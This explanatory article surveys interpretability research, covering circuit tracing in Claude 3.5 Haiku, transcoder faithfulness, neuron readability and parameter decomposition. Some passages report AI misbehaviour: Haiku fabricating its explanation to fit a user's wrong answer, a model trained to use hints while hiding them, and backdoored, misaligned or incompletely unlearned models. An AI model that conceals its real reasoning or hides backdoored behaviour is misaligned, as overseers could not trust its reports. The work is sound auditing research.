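In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. Given one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigns a probability of 98% to "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then recall its capital, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

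They sorted the important latents into groups:

| Group | Why it has this label | What it mainly promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Responds to the city | Texas |
| State | Responds to the word or concept | Texas |
| Capital | Responds to "capital", in some cases in several languages | Say a capital |
| Texas | Responds to various topics about the state, but not specifically to Dallas or Austin | Say Austin, and the output "Austin" |
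| Say a capital | Promotes the names of state or national capitals | Say Austin, and the output "Austin" |
| Say Austin | Promotes "Austin" (one latent is active on landmarks in central Texas) | The output "Austin" |

So the graph contains the two-step route. It also contains a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, which means the memorised shortcut exists too.

The results so far describe the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself. When they set the Dallas latents to minus twice their normal activations, the Texas and "say Austin" groups shut down, while "say a capital" was largely unaffected. The model's top answers became Albany and Sacramento, two other state capitals, with about a third of the probability each. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model stopped naming capitals.

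The most convincing test changed the middle step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the latents for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and added the California ones. The model answered Sacramento. Latents from other prompts worked too:

| Latents added in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
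| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas and never mentioned California, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answers. The later part of the circuit apparently uses whatever place the middle step supplies. Places that aren't US states needed much stronger interventions, perhaps because they fit this circuit less well.

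These tests are less independent of the graph than they appear. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next follows from the same arithmetic that produced the graph, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm it. But predicted effects further along can fail to appear, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the model's final output. Latents also had to be pushed to negative values when setting them to zero should have been enough, which suggests that they capture only part of the mechanism.

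### Rhymes and sums

Asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the rabbit latents there changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a sample of 25 poems, adding latents for a chosen word at the line break made the model end on that word 70% of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. (Researchers have since repeated the rhyme test with written explanations of the model's activations.)

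Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a latent that activates when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

The model needs such lookup latents because no latent can recognise a sum in one step. A latent's input adds one contribution from each number. If a latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

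The lookup latent is also active in less obvious places, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model has to work out the year of publication. Replacing it with the latent for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for several purposes.

A graph can also show that a model's explanation is made up. In one conversation, a user asked Haiku to calculate a cosine and multiply it by 5, and said they had got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then reported 0.8 as the cosine without mentioning this in its written working.

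### A quarter of prompts

The examples above are successes the researchers chose to report. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues give more detailed measurements, partly from an 18-layer model that Anthropic uses for research:

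| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without error nodes, the research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence, so it was harder than predicting ordinary text. Haiku's transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error, so its replacement model may well match Haiku less often.

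Including the error nodes makes the agreement perfect, but they leave part of the computation unexplained. On one prompt, which the research model completed with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through the latents, and the other 39% started at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the prompt. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to its source, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

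A graph also shows only active latents, but an answer can depend on a latent being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" latents were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but choosing such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

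A graph for one prompt also doesn't necessarily apply to similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The fixed weights between latents should apply more generally, but many of the largest weights connect latents that are never active together and so have no effect. Looking only at latents for two-digit addition gave a readable map, but few topics have such clear boundaries.

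### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder might predict every MLP output correctly and still compute it differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by removing latents one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a fairly good rank correlation, 0.72, with the measured effect. But when they disturbed the original model and the copy in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew a lot over further layers. Short connections in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

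One way to check the method is to apply it to a mechanism that is already known. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 small and applied it to the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

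The replication found relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the original study. One was active before the largest year in a passage, even when the year was in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year, so it could promote 62 when the war began in year 90. Another influential latent affected the output only if the war began in year 11, and a third favoured small numbers. Some of the latents look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison. Goodfire calls the overall result somewhat less clean than the known circuit, and notes that choosing latents from several prompts might improve it.

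*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a network that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. Two neurons per number are enough, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and a transcoder normally learned this method. But when one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent specifically for it. The original network doesn't treat that input specially, but the sparsity penalty favours memorising it because that takes one active latent instead of three.

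Training the transcoder to match how the original responds to small changes in the input largely removed the special latent. Olah presents these results as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds responses that a good explanation should ignore.

Another problem with cross-layer transcoders is that they can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a test on a handmade two-layer network that takes four inputs and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table, using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second.

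The penalty encourages computing a result early and writing it to many layers, because it depends on a latent's activation and the combined length of all its output directions. Four perpendicular directions of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2, so one latent that writes to four layers incurs about half the penalty of four latents that write to one layer each.

A network with only 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to replace with a table, so this result doesn't show that the same thing happened in Haiku. Evidence from real models is weaker but points the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in graphs built with cross-layer transcoders came from the first two layers, whereas with a separate transcoder for each layer, the contributions were spread evenly across layers.

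The two kinds of graph also differed on how Gemma completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation. The other showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, plus some memorised corrections. These general latents were active on 11 of 20 new verb lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* acknowledges that nobody knows the true circuit. However, the cross-layer graph probably missed something the model uses.

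The Dallas example is less vulnerable to this criticism. A transcoder that skips steps would probably omit the Texas step rather than add a false one, and swapping Texas for California worked in the original model.

### Why a head attends to one word

Frozen attention patterns leave a more obvious gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly traces this output to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the attention heads attended to that token.

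Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Before the final scaling, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions, the query *q* and the key *k*:

score = *q*ᵀ*Wk*

If each vector is a sum of latents, the score splits into one term for each pair of latents, plus terms for constants and errors. With 200 active latents at each position, there are 40,000 pairs, but researchers can sort their terms by size and look at the largest.

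Tracing a circuit also requires knowing which attention heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge may skip many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through each layer by any of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so there are 13⁵, or about 370,000, routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to a single layer. However, this makes connections through MLPs nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had solved.

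In the Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name in a small share of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The researchers also asked Haiku to pick the year the Second World War ended. Attention heads attended to option B, 1945, because "correct answer" latents were active on it, and moving those latents to another option changed the model's choice. Earlier work on Chinchilla had found heads that fetch the letter of the right answer, and this result helps explain why heads attend to that option. But error nodes obscured how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

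When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others if it doesn't. Unexpectedly, the model doesn't seem to recall the colour first and then compare. Replacing a yellow latent with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

The method still doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other words, even though all positions compete for its attention. Newer tools address related problems. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few interpretable parts, and apply this to large language models. HeadVis, released by Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is software for examining a head on a wide range of text. The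 range is useful because a head can behave differently there than on the prompts where researchers first noticed it.

Anthropic has also tried replacing attention layers. Its Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, whose latents read at one position and write at others through a learned mixture of the original heads. Kamath and colleagues decided against using them for now because errors built up from layer to layer and error nodes dominated the resulting graphs.

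### Tracing circuits in open models

Outside researchers can now use free software to compute attribution graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,840 hours. The second run would take about 18 times as long for a model about four and a half times the size, but it also uses more latents and more training text.

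Cross-layer transcoders require so much compute partly because every latent has an output direction for each later layer. In a model with 80 layers, that makes 3,240 combinations of a reading layer and a writing layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* suggests letting latents write only to the next few layers. A limit of five would reduce this to about 400 combinations and make it harder for latents to skip steps in the model's computation, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

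Reusing existing transcoders instead of training new ones greatly reduces the compute an audit needs. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma 3 model to use hints in multiple-choice questions while giving other reasons for its answers. It got 98% right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints in its reasoning. They then looked for unusual activity in the altered model using the cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind had trained on the unmodified model. However, further training can create mechanisms for which the original transcoders have no latent, and these would appear in a graph only as error.

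## Can individual neurons in large models be read directly?

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers have to train, and they can miss anything the model learns after that. Neurons are already part of the model, so reading them directly would avoid both problems. Most researchers gave up on neurons because they looked unreadable. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

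The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 study in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They scored the descriptions by simulation, in which a model predicts activations from the description alone, a method Bricken and colleagues later used for latents. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Capturing half of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual activations.

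A low score can mean that the neuron has no describable function or that the description is bad. Descriptions have improved since then. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system that splits a neuron's activity into components, describes each one separately, and revises the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. On three open models, its descriptions matched the activations better than those written in a single pass.

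There was also evidence that circuits made of neurons can be small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. On questions like the one about Dallas and Austin, small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's output.

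### A cat, a car and a V shape

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, made a much broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern language models are understandable, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project, so he was arguing against his own earlier conclusions.

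Cammarata starts with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He says both contain a V shape, because a cat has a pointed face and so does a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata said he spotted this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

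People are good at finding something in common between any two things, so the extra examples matter more than the original pair. We wouldn't expect a neuron that only combined cats and cars to respond to a pool table. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a more modest claim, because someone who knew only about the V shape wouldn't guess that cats and cars in particular activate the neuron.

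Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a clean car feature spreads over a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there to save space, something in a later layer should read it back out, but he says nothing reads that combination of neurons. It was also the only such circuit he saw, and he knows of no other published example.

### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, while keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. If the original network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, the retrained network should have mixed them too, since it was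 no bigger.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks were also legible, although superposition predicts that the smallest should be the most tangled because it has the least room. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

These are strong results for InceptionV1, although Cammarata's essay is informal and "easily interpretable" is a judgement. They are weaker evidence about language models, because Elhage and colleagues' toy networks used superposition when there were many features that were rarely active, and a language model has to represent a much larger number of rare features than an image classifier does.

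Even if every neuron represented a single feature, that wouldn't remove superposition from the rest of the model. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. If each neuron's output direction had its own meaning, the stream would hold 48 times as many meaningful directions as could be perpendicular, so they would have to overlap, which is what superposition means. Cammarata's evidence therefore bears on whether MLP neurons mix unrelated features, but a model whose neurons don't mix them could still have superposition in its residual stream.

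### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons do respond to several things, and Cammarata thinks this is mostly because of what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already responds to, and then to things related to those. In his example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily conclude that it combined unrelated things.

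The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find. They too were expanding in reasonable ways, to features related to the ones they already detected.

Bad tools can make a neuron look less interpretable than it is. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. These inputs seemed to be an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

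Both hypotheses allow a neuron to have several meanings, but they predict different false alarms when an auditor uses a neuron to detect bomb-making. If recursive generalization is right, the false alarms should come from related subjects like demolition or fireworks, so the auditor knows where to look for them. If the neuron is in superposition, they could come from unrelated subjects like knitting, and the auditor would have to search everything.

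### Why 1.7% and 90% don't compare

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and roughly 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3. As thezvi points out, the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.7%, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

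They don't even count the same units. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can hardly go below zero. Neurons in Qwen and many other current models have two input vectors, *g* and *u*, and their activation is

*a*(*x*) = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that turns the neuron on, and the second can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add or subtract its output vector. The audit counts these as two separate poles, so a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two successes, even if the jobs are unrelated. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

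Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he used modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning.

| Model | What was examined | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 307,200 neurons | A short description by GPT-4 captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
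| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

The first two rows are for the same model, and sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different criterion. The newer model can explain at most the remaining 20 points, and counting poles may account for some of those.

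A hypothetical neuron shows how much the criterion matters. Suppose its activation is 10 on the word "Titanic", with random activity of standard deviation 0.5 on every token. It is fair to say that this neuron has one main job, and the description "Titanic" identifies that job exactly. But if one token in 1,000 is "Titanic", the description captures only 29% of the variance, so the neuron fails the 50% test. If someone picks test passages in which one token in 50 is "Titanic", the same description captures 89%, and the neuron passes.

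Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on such choices, especially on how far into the weak activations one looks. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to things like other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier text. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

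### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata promised more detail on Kimi K3 in a companion paper. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with Cammarata as a co-author, but it studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model about an eightieth of K3's size. The claim about K3 therefore has much less published evidence behind it.

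For Qwen they make three claims:

1. **Most activations hardly matter.** They set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range.
2. **Neurons have few roles.** They traced what drives a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.
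3. **Short descriptions predict activations.** AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in several ways.

In one test, a judge model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy. A judge given the description "ships" for a neuron that responds to the Titanic would still do well, because random passages seldom mention ships. In another test, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They had therefore found something each neuron responds to, though it could respond to other things as well.

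In the most informative test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, then put back activations that a judge had predicted from the neuron's description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model. The repair works only if the description is right about when the neuron is active and how strongly.

The first claim also needs care. The GPT-4 autoencoder showed that a modest rise in loss can represent a lot of learning, so the 2.9% rise may not be negligible. The weak activations may have little effect on average but still matter on some inputs.

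Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, which is easier to defend than the claim that each neuron has one meaning.

### "Not a significant update"

The essay had a mixed reception. Dean Ball of OpenAI said the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. In his longer piece, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he is more careful and allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that. One observer whom thezvi quotes noticed that the most excited people didn't work on interpretability, while researchers who did, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine.

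Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also objects, in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and says several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection has force because whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning or two is partly a matter of taste, and the 90% figure would change with the answer.

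Cammarata replies that the number of meanings a neuron has matters less than why they are grouped. He would treat a neuron that means two or three things as one neuron with a few meanings that belong together in the network's processing. He says that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't found a good explanation for it yet. This is sometimes true, as the "pr" neuron showed, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because someone can always claim that a neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture is awaiting a better explanation. Predictions about new text are the best protection against this, and the companion paper is stronger than the essay because it includes them.

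*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, cites two other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a label is a very small part of a full explanation. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 input and output weights, which could hold about 3,000 bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter. If a word carries 10 bits, a 20-word label carries 200. So someone could label every neuron correctly and still have less than a tenth of what the neurons might contain, and the labels wouldn't cover the attention heads. ARC wants an explanation that also accounts for the rest.

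### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream once it activates, whereas most audits examine what activates it. Shone and Dunlap did the work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

The neuron's output vector *v* is a list of numbers, so they needed a way to read it. The simplest way is the logit lens, which converts a vector into scores for output tokens as if it came from the last layer. Shone and Dunlap used a newer tool called the J-lens. As *MicroLens* (2026) explains, the J-lens relies on the average Jacobian, a matrix *J* that records how small changes at one layer affect the top of the stream, averaged over web text. Leaving out the model's final rescaling, the result is

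token scores = *UJv*

where *U* is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token. If the highest scores go to "John", " John" and "Johannes", then the neuron probably promotes the name John.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to output "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic because the two topics are unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases.

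Shone and Dunlap use this approach to revisit three common objections to neurons:

- **A neuron responds to unrelated inputs.** This is often true, but in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- **Layers represent things differently, so neurons in different layers are hard to compare.** They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.
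- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** They agree. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow what is going on.

The first result is the most surprising, and it is compatible with considerable polysemanticity. A neuron has only one output vector, so its output may well have a single meaning even if the neuron is active on unrelated inputs. A later layer then has to handle "John" from two sources. The J-lens also translates everything into tokens, so the output vector could include a concept that no word expresses without that concept appearing in the scores.

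### Detection, steering and unlearning

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* describes attempts to use neurons for safety work on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons based on their automated descriptions, their J-lens scores and the passages that activate them most. This required no training or labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as vectors from trained methods did. Neurons therefore seem most useful when there are no labelled examples, for instance because the problem is new.

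Shone and Dunlap also compared original models, neuron by neuron, with versions finetuned to have faults. Some had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training, so a neuron's label from the original model should often remain useful after finetuning.

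Shone and Dunlap's last case study is about unlearning, which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that they took 23 public models that other people had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks, and tested them on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. By the standard scoring, accuracy had fallen towards chance. But when they compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

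Individual neurons helped show how unlearning can block an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. In the models that scored best on forgetting, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, while staying only weakly active on other text. Their output disrupts the calculation of the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Other unlearning methods seem to let the answer form in the middle layers and then suppress it near the end, which also damages the model's performance on unrelated text.

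This is good evidence that examining neurons can reveal something that standard test scores miss. Comparing the probabilities of the answers was enough to reveal the surviving knowledge, but finding the mechanism required looking at the neurons. The study didn't test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Many readable neurons at once

Reading neurons individually doesn't show what they do together. Nanda gives a deliberately silly example in Hindustan Times, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active along with a neuron for socks. Someone who read only the two neurons' labels would not discover the plan.

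Such a combination matters only if some later part of the model responds to it, because neurons within a layer just add their vectors to the residual stream. In the best case, a single later neuron is active only when both vectors are present. That neuron should have its own label, something like "pointed objects with socks", and an auditor who reads all the labels could find it. But the response could also be spread over a thousand later neurons that each shift slightly, or an attention head could use the combination to determine which tokens it attends to. In either case, no single neuron would have a suspicious label.

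Reading individual neurons directly is harder in larger models because they have more neurons. Kimi K3 runs 18 experts per layer on each token, or about 5 million neurons across its 93 layers. If the weakest 92.2% could be ignored, as in the smaller Qwen model, about 400,000 activations per token would remain. If 2% to 4% of the neuron poles in the whole model were not understood, as in Qwen3-32B, that would leave 10 to 20 million poles unexplained.

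Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to understand because their neurons are more specialised, and so easier to recognise, and because explaining one neuron limits the possible explanations of those around it, as in a crossword. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than finding one fuzzy concept like deception, which is probably made up of many smaller parts that nobody has named yet. He calls the most optimistic version of this view highly speculative. ARC's experience is less encouraging, since knowing what some of the neurons did in a network of 432 parameters was not enough to explain its accuracy.

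A more direct test would be to replace a whole layer of neurons with activations predicted from their descriptions and measure how well the model still works. Gao and colleagues did something similar with the latents of GPT-2 small. The 73% reported by Tigges and colleagues comes from predicting one neuron's activations while the rest of the model keeps its real ones, so it doesn't show whether small errors in thousands of neurons would cancel out or add up.

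## Would splitting up the weights, or training sparser networks, give simpler circuits?

Researchers have tried to make a model's weights easier to read, both by splitting the weights of an ordinary trained network into simple parts and by training new networks in which almost every weight is zero. This is more direct than labeling neurons, which leaves out most of what the weights contain, or using transcoders, which replace the weights with something else.

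### Writing the weights as a sum

Take all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, *θ*. Parameter decomposition looks for components, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

*θ* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P_C*

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which has three aims:

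1. **Faithful:** the components add up to the original weights.
2. **Minimal:** the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
3. **Simple:** each component involves few layers, and few directions within a layer.

The components must be faithful, minimal and simple. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and minimal but not simple. Making every weight its own component is faithful and simple but not minimal, because most inputs would need a huge number of them. A good component might be the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue. These weights may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but deleting them together should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use the fact.

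For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the *k* components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original.

Braun and colleagues tested this on networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, including the one that stores five features as a pentagon. Its matrix *W* has five columns, and the network uses a column only when that column's feature is active. The right components are therefore five matrices, each with one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere. APD found these components, and their directions were almost exactly right, but their lengths were about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisation methods would have found at most two components, because *W* has only two rows.

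A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so the functions must share neurons. APD found a component for each function, even when the neurons were spread over two layers, though some components also included part of a second function.

### Testing components with random masks

APD isn't practical for language models because every component is as large as the network. Splitting GPT-2 small into 10,000 components would mean storing more than a trillion numbers. APD also works only for a narrow range of *k*, and nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a language model uses on a given input.

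*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form *uvᵀ*. A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation points along *v* and writes that amount along *u*. For an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Subcomponents that work together can be grouped afterwards.

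Instead of choosing *k*, SPD trains small networks to predict an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and full strength. Training requires the output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

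Multiplying subcomponents by random amounts can reveal those that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so testing only complete removal could make both seem unnecessary. If the first is multiplied by 0.9 and the second by 0.2, the score changes by 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5, which shows that the network's output depends on them.

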